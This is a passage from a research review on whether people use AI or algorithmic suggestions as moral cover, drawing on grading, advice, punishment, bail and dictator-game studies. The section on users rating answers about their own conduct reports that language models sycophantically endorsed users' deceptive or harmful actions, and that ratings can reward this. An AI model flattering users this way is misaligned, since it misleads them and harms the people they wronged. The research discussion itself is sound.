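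Other results make this explanation less convincing. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers in both versions thought human graders were more able than the AI. In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou calls this conflict between what teachers said and did the most surprising finding. Teachers who let a harsh mark stand may also have rated the grader favourably afterwards to justify their decision.

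This may be partly because teachers distrusted the harsh colleague. Their ratings of a human grader changed with the direction of the error, while their ratings of the AI stayed much the same. The difference between human and AI was also largest when the mark was generous, so teachers seem to have thought less of a human grader for being harsh. If so, the AI may have had no special authority, and teachers may just have been more willing to overrule an unfair colleague. A group that saw no suggested mark would help settle this, and the same team has registered a follow-up that includes one (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*).

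Moral cover could also produce the asymmetry. Teachers may feel bad about giving a low mark and welcome the thought that an AI is responsible for it, whereas they need no excuse for a generous mark. The link with perceived responsibility is consistent with this. But the teachers had no reason to want a low mark. Each completed survey earned a charity €0.50, no real student depended on the grade, and typing an 8 was as easy as typing a 5.

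The result still makes it harder to tell excuses from honest errors among raters who do have a stake. If raters are slower to overrule a strict AI for honest reasons, and the strict verdict is also the profitable one, their deference will look self-serving. A fair comparison would have to make the strict verdict profitable for some raters and the generous one profitable for others.

### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

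People may also follow advice because they dislike having to choose. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". Their analysis covers the 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source.

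When ChatGPT argued for pushing the stranger, 70% of participants thought pushing was right, compared with 27% when it argued against pushing. When it gave advice without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The moral advisor had about the same influence, with figures of 75% and 18% with an argument and 78% and 19% without one. Participants found advice with an argument more plausible, but were no more likely to follow it.

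Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice gives people an easy way out of a moral dilemma, because choosing between two bad outcomes is distressing and any recommendation lets them stop deliberating. Afterwards, people look for a reason to have followed it. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their advisor as less of a moral authority than those with the moral advisor did, but they rated the same words as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that these participants were making up for ChatGPT's lack of authority by finding more merit in its advice.

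Using advice to escape a dilemma falls somewhere between honest error and moral cover. Like moral cover, it makes an uncomfortable choice easier, but it can work with either verdict, whereas an excuse helps only with a verdict the person already has some reason to want. When ChatGPT gave an argument, changing its recommendation changed the share of participants in favour of pushing by 43 percentage points. At least 43% of those participants must therefore have been willing to give whichever verdict the advice recommended, which is hard to explain if most of them wanted a particular verdict from the start.

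The evidence that people were escaping a burden is indirect. Krügel and colleagues did not measure whether participants felt relieved, or compare the dilemma with an easier question. Anchoring could also explain why the argument made no difference, because a bare answer is enough to anchor a judgment. Hüholt and Szech's experiment gives the idea of escape some independent support, since people who found a charitable decision very difficult were more likely to delegate it.

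A more recent experiment found that reasons do matter. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) put 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. A control group answered without hearing other answers. Other participants first heard answers from either recordings presented as an AI or people following a script on a video call. For 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people consider right. Some participants in the AI group heard only the answers, while others also heard a sentence or two of ethical reasoning.

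By the researchers' measure, participants conformed more when the AI gave reasons than when it gave only answers, and about as much as they did to a group of people. But each condition had only about 40 participants, and the paper's description of the measure is confusing, because the reference answers come from a control group that received no advice, yet closeness to those answers is counted as following the advice. Krügel and colleagues had a much larger sample and a simpler measure, so their result deserves more weight.

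Both results could be right. Krügel's participants faced one dilemma and had little chance to judge whether their adviser was any good, while Venerina's heard one strange answer after another. Several of Venerina's participants who got no reasons told interviewers that the AI must be poorly trained, but some who heard its reasoning thought it knew more about morality than they did. Reasons may therefore matter more when people see enough of a model's answers to start doubting it. Most raters judge many items in a row, which makes their situation more like that of Venerina's participants.

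The same experiment also compared what people said aloud with what they wrote down. Among participants who answered alongside other people, 56% of spoken answers differed from the participant's private answer, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People seem to have agreed with the group partly to avoid disapproval, and to have felt little need to please the AI. One participant who had heard only the AI's answers asked what an AI could do to them, and said that a crowd might judge them.

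Some participants who had followed the AI's reasoning said the decision was still entirely their own. Persuasion explains this better than a wish to hand responsibility to a machine. But Krügel's participants seem to have found merit in advice after following it, and Venerina's may likewise have come to feel that the AI's verdicts were their own after following them.

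## Whether following a suggestion reduces blame

An excuse meant for other people works only if they accept it. Researchers have tested this by letting people punish, reward or judge someone who had relied on a machine, and the results conflict. Evidence from American courts also suggests that judges decide differently when they can cite an official recommendation to justify their decisions.

### Punishing people who took selfish advice

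Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) ran the most direct test in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*. They first asked 60 people to choose between two payments. The selfish option gave the chooser 100 points (£4) and a carbon-offset charity nothing, while the prosocial option gave the chooser 60 points and the charity 40. Before choosing, most of them read advice written by GPT-4 or another participant that recommended one of the options.

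The researchers then recruited 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 punishing a chooser, who lost three points for every point spent. Evaluators decided how much to punish the chooser for each combination of advice and choice. They knew what the advice recommended and who or what had written it, but didn't read it.

| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment | Responsibility (0 = all the chooser's, 100 = all the adviser's) |
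|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | – |
| Selfish, from a human | 4.35 | 38 |
| Selfish, from an AI | 4.33 | 36 |
| Prosocial, from a human | 6.21 | 16 |
| Prosocial, from an AI | 6.03 | 17 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment for a selfish choice by about 20%, while ignoring prosocial advice increased it by about 13%. If a model suggests the honest verdict and the rater enters the profitable one, onlookers may therefore judge the rater more harshly than if the model had made no suggestion.

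The sums were small. After average deductions, a selfish chooser still ended up ahead of a prosocial one by about 30 points without advice, 34 after selfish advice, and 27 after prosocial advice. The advice therefore changed the reward for selfishness by no more than 16 pence.

Evaluators also seem to dislike people who ignore advice, whatever it recommends. They spent slightly more punishing prosocial choosers who had ignored selfish advice (2.2 points) than those who had received no advice (1.9). Ignoring advice mattered much more when the choice was selfish, so this dislike can't explain the whole pattern. But it suggests that a rater who overrides a suggestion might lose some goodwill even when the override is right.

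Evaluators punished choosers no differently whether the adviser was a human or an AI. For selfish advice, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gap of more than about a third of a point. Leib and colleagues had expected human advisers to take more of the blame, and the responsibility ratings leaned slightly that way. The researchers suggest the difference may have been too small for evaluators to pay to reflect it in their punishment. The wording may also have mattered, because the responsibility question asked evaluators to divide responsibility between chooser and adviser, while the punishment question mentioned only the chooser.

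The experiment probably made evaluators focus on the advice more than an ordinary onlooker would. Each evaluator saw every version and answered questions about the advice before deciding each punishment. Someone who heard about a single selfish choice might not ask whether anybody had recommended it.

### When judging is the person's job

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) found no such leniency for judges. Their respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In the first experiment, with about 2,800 Americans, respondents blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale for following an algorithm's recommendation than for deciding alone. Overruling an algorithm that had recommended prison added about 6 points. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the judge's blame. In a second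 experiment, with 1,423 people, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant, so the evidence that the algorithm didn't protect the judge is stronger than the evidence that it increased the blame.

The two studies' results may differ because a judge has a duty to think independently and someone choosing between two payments does not. In the second experiment, respondents were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on their own judgment if the judge had agreed with the algorithm, and people who said so blamed the judge more. A rater whose job is to check a model's answers also has a duty to think independently. If that duty explains the difference, the 20% reduction found by Leib and colleagues overstates the protection a rater would get.

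The comparison is imperfect because the judge had nothing to gain from releasing the driver, and the versions with and without advice differed somewhat in wording. But organisations don't seem to avoid blame either. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that citizens held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human.

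### Letting a machine act for you

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, report that people who delegated were treated more leniently. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and chose the amount in advance for each kind of success or failure.

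On average, people rewarded even failures. Participants who relied on their own answers and failed received €0.85, while those who delegated to an algorithm that failed received €1.30. Delegating to a human made no clear difference (€0.83, compared with €0.73 for failing alone). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

This evidence is weak. The result for the algorithm was barely significant (p = 0.041), it was one of four comparisons, and the researchers did not directly test whether the gap was larger for algorithms than for humans. People who delegated to the algorithm also received €0.32 more than others after a success. That difference was not significant, but it is not much smaller than the €0.44 after a failure. Participants may have approved of using the algorithm whatever the result.

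Nobody in this experiment gained from a failure, so participants were excusing bad luck or poor judgment rather than selfishness. That may be why delegating to a human gave no protection from blame here, although it did in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. Participants didn't seem to anticipate the leniency, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

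People seem to be less forgiving when a machine divides money than when a person does. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked a total of 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were in two games. In one experiment, participants rated every whole-pound split of £10, made by either a person or a language model acting for that person. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would find acceptable. They rated the model's splits as less appropriate on average, although the most common response did not change. In a game where the recipient could refuse an offer, people also found it more appropriate to refuse one from a machine.

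*Decision making following advice from humans and AI* (DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom, 2026) is a trial of three studies, registered in August 2026 and now under way. It uses similar ratings to study advice, which is closer to a suggested answer. In one study, 950 people rate how appropriate it is to split $10 in various ways after a human or an AI advises keeping $8 or splitting evenly, or after no advice. In another, 1,200 people receive the same kinds of advice and choose a split themselves. In the third, another 120 people predict the most common choice after an AI advises keeping $8.

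If people keep more after selfish AI advice and others find this more acceptable, the advice may be working as a social excuse. If others do not find it more acceptable, the people keeping more may be excusing themselves or anchoring on $8. The trial was due to end on 13 November 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Judging oneself and judging others

People may accept an excuse from themselves more readily than from others. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 587 Americans to imagine that either they or a person called Riley had divided $10 in a dictator game. Some imagined an even split, and others imagined a selfish one in which the divider kept $8. Before the choice, an AI adviser called Delphi had described the $8/$2 split as either ethical or unethical. Participants rated the decision from −50 (very bad, or a lot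 of blame) to 50 (very good, or a lot of praise).

| Who kept the $8 | Delphi had called the split ethical | Delphi had called the split unethical |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | −11.6 | −18.2 |
| Riley | −20.8 | −12.9 |

Participants were kinder to themselves than to Riley when Delphi had rated the split acceptable, and harsher on themselves than on Riley when it had not. Dong and Bocian read this as evidence that people shift responsibility to the AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's.

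Delphi's approval made participants rate themselves 6.6 points better but, surprisingly, Riley 7.9 points worse. In the punishment experiment, by contrast, evaluators were more lenient when a stranger had followed selfish advice. Perhaps participants judged Riley more harshly because asking an AI whether a selfish split is ethical looks like seeking permission.

Another of Dong and Bocian's experiments, with about 280 people, complicates that explanation. Participants rated a man or a woman who had kept $8, either with Delphi's approval or without consulting it. Approval improved the average rating from −9.9 to −0.5 when the person shared the participant's gender, but barely changed it when they did not (−8.6 and −7.6). Onlookers may therefore accept the excuse mainly from people they already favour.

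Dong and Bocian inferred how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI rather than measuring it directly. In the experiment with Riley, they relied on the effect of Delphi's verdict. In an earlier experiment, 391 people imagined that they or someone else owned a self-driving car and had chosen its driving style, which in one scenario led to an accident. They rated the car's own abilities, such as sensing its surroundings, at 3.9 out of 7 if they were the owner and 3.5 if someone else was. The researchers used these ratings as a stand-in for responsibility. All the scenarios were imaginary, so participants had no real money to keep or real wrong to excuse.

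If the pattern holds for real choices, raters may expect more sympathy than they would get, but expecting it would still be enough to give them moral cover.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from March 2011 to June 2013 for signs that expected blame changes real decisions. After an arrest, a court official described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set the conditions of release within a few minutes. Albright calls a decision "lenient" if the defendant did not have to post money to leave jail, and "harsh" otherwise.

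The algorithm was an old-fashioned checklist. Officials added up points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and Kentucky had used risk scores of some kind since 1976. Judges could hear the risk level but not the number of points.

In June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases qualified, but judges had previously set lenient bail in only 32%. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Predictions and recommendations are usually introduced together, but these judges already had the predictions and the law did not change the scoring, so Albright could study the recommendations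 separately.

Albright compares two models of how a recommendation might work. In both, judges care only about criticism of their decisions. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released on lenient bail is rearrested or misses court, and *c* the cost to the judge if that happens. Let *j* be the chance that a defendant stays in jail under harsh bail, and *k* the cost to the judge of keeping someone there. The judge chooses harsh bail if *j* × *k* is less than *p* × *c*. (If a defendant misbehaves after harsh bail, the judge looks right to have been harsh and pays nothing.)

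If recommendations only convey information about risk, the new law should not have changed judges' decisions, because judges already had the risk levels and *p* stayed the same. In the rival model, a recommendation lowers *c*, because a judge who followed it can point to it when something goes wrong. Suppose *p* is 20%, *c* is 10, *j* is 50% and *k* is 3. The judge's expected loss is then 1.5 from harsh bail (*jk*) and 2 from lenient bail (*pc*), so the judge chooses harsh bail. If the recommendation lowers *c* to 7, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 1.4, and the judge chooses lenient bail for the same defendant even though the predicted risk is still 20%.

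Albright tested these predictions in two ways. The first was comparing low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the law. Relative to high-risk cases, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law to check that.

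The other test used cases close to the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but only the one with 13 received a lenient recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail. The recommendation was only part of the reason, because these defendants also had a "moderate" label instead of a "high" one and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with 14 points who received lenient bail.

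Even this figure may be too high. The law also required judges to consider risk levels, so part of the change could come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

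The remaining 20% sets a limit on the error. If the whole 6.5-point gap before the law came from the label, and judges used the label in 80% of cases, its full effect would be about 8.1 points. New use of the levels could then explain a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is where Albright's estimate of 30–40% more lenient decisions in marginal cases comes from. (An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put the increase at 50%.)

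This range doesn't include sampling error, and it assumes that judges who had ignored the risk levels would react to them as other judges did. But Albright found a similar change in cases where the label could have given judges very little information. Among people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are hard to explain if recommendations only convey predictions. But Albright inferred reduced liability from the pattern of decisions, and did not observe what judges feared or whether anyone blamed them less. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, because overruling it took a little effort, or because they anchored on it. It may also have persuaded them that jailing people was worse than they had thought, which would raise *k* and have the same effect as lowering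 *c*. Models in which recommendations alter preferences would also fit the results. In a summary for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright describes recommendations more broadly as changing "the cost of certain decisions".

Other research on bail suggests that judges do care about public blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. But detention is also the politically safer choice, so these judges may have followed the recommendation because they feared looking soft, rather than because it would shield them from blame.

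If judges expect an algorithm to protect them from the public, the experiments by Ozer and colleagues suggest they may be mistaken. Kentucky's judges could also have been thinking of other audiences, such as the legislators who wrote the recommendation. The judges had a state law to point to, which is a better defence than a label from a language model.

In Albright's model, harsh bail is the self-protective choice because it spares the judge criticism at the defendant's expense, so lenient bail isn't self-serving in the usual sense either. If the recommendation did reduce judges' liability, it made them less self-protective. A rater who fears a penalty for an unusual but correct verdict might likewise need some cover to give it.

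### Blame when nobody knows the rater

Most of these studies measure how onlookers react, or how judges act when they may expect criticism from onlookers. Many raters work anonymously, so the people who later use the system can't tell whom to blame for approving a bad answer, whether or not a model suggested that answer. An excuse that reduces strangers' punishment by a fifth is therefore of little use to these raters.

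An employer can usually trace a verdict to a rater's account, but none of these experiments asked employers what they would do. Courts don't necessarily accept reliance on AI as an excuse. Leib and colleagues mention American lawyers who were fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated material. But those lawyers had chosen to use AI themselves. A company that shows raters suggested answers may find it harder to object when a rater accepts one.

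Raters can also blame themselves, and this probably matters most when nobody else is watching. In the closest evidence, Dong and Bocian's participants judged themselves less harshly when an AI had approved of a selfish split, but they only imagined keeping the money.

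## Whether raters have anything to gain, and whether training data dilutes responsibility

A rater has something to excuse only if one verdict benefits them more than another, and often no verdict does. Suppose a rater paid by the hour, with no time pressure, compares two poems by a language model. Either verdict earns the same pay and takes one click, and the rater doesn't care which poem wins. If a model suggests that the first poem is better, the rater may anchor on the suggestion or defer to it, but has no self-serving choice to excuse.

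The pay scheme can change this. A rater who earns a fixed sum per pair gains by not reading the poems, whichever one wins. An AI suggestion gives that rater a reason to choose the suggested poem, because agreeing with the model is probably a safer way to skip the reading than picking at random.

### Pay, loyalty and projects

Even a small amount of money per item can matter. At $10 an hour, two minutes saved is worth about 33 cents, and a rater paid per item can save that time again on the next one. Beck and colleagues offered an accuracy bonus that made no meaningful difference, but an average participant could expect only about a third of that amount from it. Speed targets can put similar pressure on hourly raters. Popular Science reported complaints of overwork among Google's contract raters, but those complaints aren't evidence of how the pressure affects verdicts.

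The closest direct evidence is the effect of requiring participants to type corrections in Beck's experiment. Participants earned a flat fee, so this effect shows that people avoid effort, but not that they respond to piece rates. No experiment seems to have compared raters paid per item with raters paid by the hour while also varying whether they see a suggestion.

Political and group loyalties probably affect many labels, since research links raters' identities to what they call toxic. Showing that loyal raters feel guilty about this is harder. The Princeton and Dartmouth students who counted more fouls by the other team seem to have believed their counts, and a rater who sincerely sees no insult in a comment doesn't need an AI suggestion to justify calling it harmless. Suggestions may therefore give less moral cover to partisans than to raters who know they are skipping a check.

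People may also care what a model learns from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist messages, and it was offline within 16 hours. They pursued a particular result without a suggested answer to give them moral cover, though many of them were probably just enjoying the mischief.

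Staff who review their own company's model have a more obvious stake, since a pass lets their project go ahead. All the evidence here comes from other settings, such as the experiments in which students assigned to the plaintiff's side predicted higher awards than students assigned to the defendant's. A reviewer could also have a reason to reject the model, because a model that fails in public may damage the reputation of whoever approved it. Colleagues usually know who signed off on a review, so a reviewer could use an automated grader's "pass" as an excuse to give other people.

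### Users who rate answers about their own conduct

Ordinary users also rate AI answers, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use those ratings in training. Nobody pays these users for a particular verdict, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they behaved badly in a quarrel generally hopes to hear that they didn't.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception, illegal acts or other harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a mild example from the study. Someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained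 that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, including one in which participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with the AI. Even one exchange with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and surer that they were in the right. Participants trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers as better, and were more willing to use it again. Some personal traits made a difference, but flattery remained the main influence, so the results don't seem to depend on a few unusually gullible people.

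These results look a lot like moral cover, but a sincere change of mind would produce them too. Refusing to apologise spares the user some discomfort but hurts someone else, and the AI's approval makes refusing easier without making it any less hurtful. However, a person who thinks the AI is a fair judge has some reason to feel surer after it agrees with them. The experiments compared flattering AI with unflattering AI, so they can't show whether people accept welcome verdicts more readily than unwelcome ones.

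Part of the effect may come from what the AI left out. In an exploratory analysis, flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Users then have less to prompt them to think about the person they may have hurt, much as a dictator who doesn't click the button never learns what the recipient lost, although these users didn't choose to avoid the information.

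Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at users' ratings of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They studied "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, moral judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. Users who risked handing their moral judgment to the AI nearly always asked for its verdict outright, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer.

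The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average interaction. This held for all three kinds of risk and across subject areas, so the gap can't be explained simply by people who ask for personal advice being easier to please than people who ask for code.

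The ratings differed when the transcript contained signs of actual harm. Approval was well below average if users seemed to have adopted the AI's moral judgments or acted on its advice against their own values, perhaps because many of these transcripts included expressions of regret. Approval stayed above average if users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. An immediate thumbs-up is therefore weak evidence of whether the user would still approve a month later.

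These data can't show that flattery or deference caused the higher ratings, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a less accommodating answer. It is also uncertain how much such ratings affect training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model scored them. Selecting the highest-scoring replies neither reduced the rate of disempowering ones nor raised it much. Developers had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so a model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might behave differently.

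Both studies make it plausible that users have a stake, but neither shows that their ratings are self-serving. To show that, a study would need to find that uninvolved people rate the same answers lower. The Reddit replies suggest that uninvolved people often take a harsher view of the conduct, but the people who wrote them were not rating the AI.

A crowd worker who accepts a model's suggested label may use it to excuse their verdict, whereas a user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up is rewarding an excuse they have already received for how they treated someone else. If developers train on such ratings, the model may learn to supply more excuses.

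### When other people's data also count

A rater's verdict is usually one of thousands in a training set, so the rater can think it hardly matters. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested whether people become more selfish when their choices make up a smaller part of an algorithm's training data.

Students in Frankfurt earned points by doing tedious tasks. The researchers then paired them and made one member of each pair the dictator. Dictators made 30 choices between two ways of paying themselves and their partner. The selfish option always paid the dictator at least as much as the other option, and in many of the choices it paid the partner less. One of the 30 choices, drawn at random, counted for real money. An algorithm then learned from the choices and made a 31st on its own, which also counted for real money. Everybody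 knew this in advance.

The treatments differed in whose choices trained the algorithm:

| Training data for the 31st choice | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dictator's own | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Half the dictator's, half another dictator's | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% the dictator's, 99% other dictators' | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |
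| Only the dictator's own, but the algorithm chose for a different pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |

When interests conflicted, sharing the training with either one or 99 other dictators raised the proportion of selfish choices by about 14 percentage points (p = 0.010 and p = 0.019, respectively). The result resembles that of the earlier game in which two dictators decided together, and it suggests that people care more about whether they alone are responsible than about their exact share of the responsibility.

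Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight dictators gave to their partner's money. In their model, a dictator who is already ahead gives the partner's points a weight of β and their own points a weight of 1 − β, so they will give up one point if the partner gains more than (1 − β)/β points. The estimate of β was 0.39 when dictators trained the algorithm alone, which means the partner had to gain more than about 1.6 points for each point the dictator gave up. When dictators supplied only 1% of the data, the estimate was 0.25 and the partner had to gain more than about 3 points.

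Dictators who trained an algorithm for a different pair were no more selfish than those who trained it for themselves (last row of the table), even though they had no influence over their own payment from it. This is evidence against the explanation that dictators who supplied 1% of the data took more in the 30 games to make up for having almost no influence over their own payment from the algorithm. Dictators who trained it for a different pair were still solely responsible for how it affected somebody, and Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing the training gave people an excuse.

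That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because the researchers didn't measure guilt or how responsible the dictators felt. The groups were also small, and the differences were significant only at the 10% level after adjustment for gender, age, field of study and semester. Dictators with less influence may instead have thought less about their choices. Someone in a hurry might look only at their own payment, though random clicking can't explain the result, since it would have pulled the shares toward 50%.

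As further evidence, Klockmann and colleagues report that dictators who believed others had trained the algorithm selfishly were more selfish themselves, but that this link was not significant among those who supplied 1% of the data. They suggest that people who know they don't matter have no need to justify themselves by thinking badly of others. The estimates are too imprecise to support this. For each additional selfish choice that dictators expected from the algorithm, their own selfish choices were 5 points higher in the 1% group and 8 points higher among those who shared the training with one other person. With about 30 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

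The published version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), is worded more confidently. It reports that diffused responsibility led to algorithms that favoured selfish decisions, and again describes large shared datasets as an excuse for selfish behaviour.

In every treatment, the dictator alone decided the payment from the randomly drawn game. Dictators took more of that money when the training data was shared, even though sharing it did not reduce their responsibility for the payment. If the result is reliable, having an excuse for only some of a choice's consequences may make people feel freer about all of them.

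Applying the result to raters requires some care, because dilution can give them a real reason to skip a check as well as an excuse. In the experiment, dilution reduced the dictator's gain from the algorithm and the partner's loss in the same proportion, so a dictator who weighed one against the other had no reason to choose differently. A rater who skips a check saves the same two minutes however many other people are labelling, but one wrong label does less harm as the dataset grows. Some raters may honestly conclude that a careful check isn't worth the time, but if they all do, the combined harm may still be large.

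### Telling people whom their data will affect

One possible remedy is to tell raters that what the model learns will affect other people. A companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), used the same 30 games but told some dictators that their choices would also help train an algorithm for a pair of participants in a later session.

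| What the dictator knew | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm would choose only for the dictator's own pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The data would also affect a future pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, and the dictator would get half as much as the future dictator got from the algorithm | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of getting half as much as the future recipient instead | 58.7% | 48.4% |
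| No future pair, but a 50% chance that the algorithm's payments to dictator and recipient would be swapped | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Telling dictators that their data would help decide what a future pair of strangers earned had no detectable effect. Selfish choices fell sharply only when dictators might end up in the future recipient's position (p < 0.001, compared with dictators who were sure to be in the future dictator's position). Dictators who might end up as the recipient also took about 41% longer to make each choice.

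Self-interest accounts for some of that fall, because a dictator who may be paid like a recipient has a reason to want recipients treated well. The researchers calculated that self-interest alone would have raised the weight dictators gave to their partner's money by 0.10. The weight actually rose by 0.16 when the dictator was ahead and by 0.29 when behind. Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fairer rules if they don't know which position they will occupy.

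Comparing the last two rows could show concern for the future pair more directly. Someone who cared only about money should have been more selfish in the version with a future pair, because less of their own payment depended on the swap. The dictators were instead less selfish, but this difference was much less certain and mostly lost statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

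The two studies don't fit together perfectly. If dictators didn't mind affecting strangers through an algorithm, it is unclear why they became more selfish when other people's data diluted their influence. Perhaps people feel responsible for an outcome when they alone decide it, and don't feel more responsible when it affects more people. If so, a notice telling raters that millions of people will use the model may do very little to make them feel responsible. Most raters also have little reason to fear that the model's mistakes will affect them, and that prospect was the only thing that clearly changed the dictators' behaviour. Users who rate an assistant and will keep asking it for advice are a partial exception.

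### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

Treiman and colleagues' 2023 experiments had more encouraging results. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI, and saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder.

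In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than those who weren't. They expected to face this AI in a later session with higher bonuses, so they may have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment therefore added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group also rejected more unfair offers than people who weren't training an AI, and about as many as people training one for themselves.

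*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though they knew their responses no longer trained anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

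Participants in the 2023 experiments gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so a $3 offer was worth 15 cents if its round was chosen, and rejecting it cost about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. The webcam icon, which the comparison group didn't see, may also have made participants feel watched. This would be a less flattering explanation than a wish to make AI fair, but it doesn't as easily explain why the behaviour continued after the training ended.

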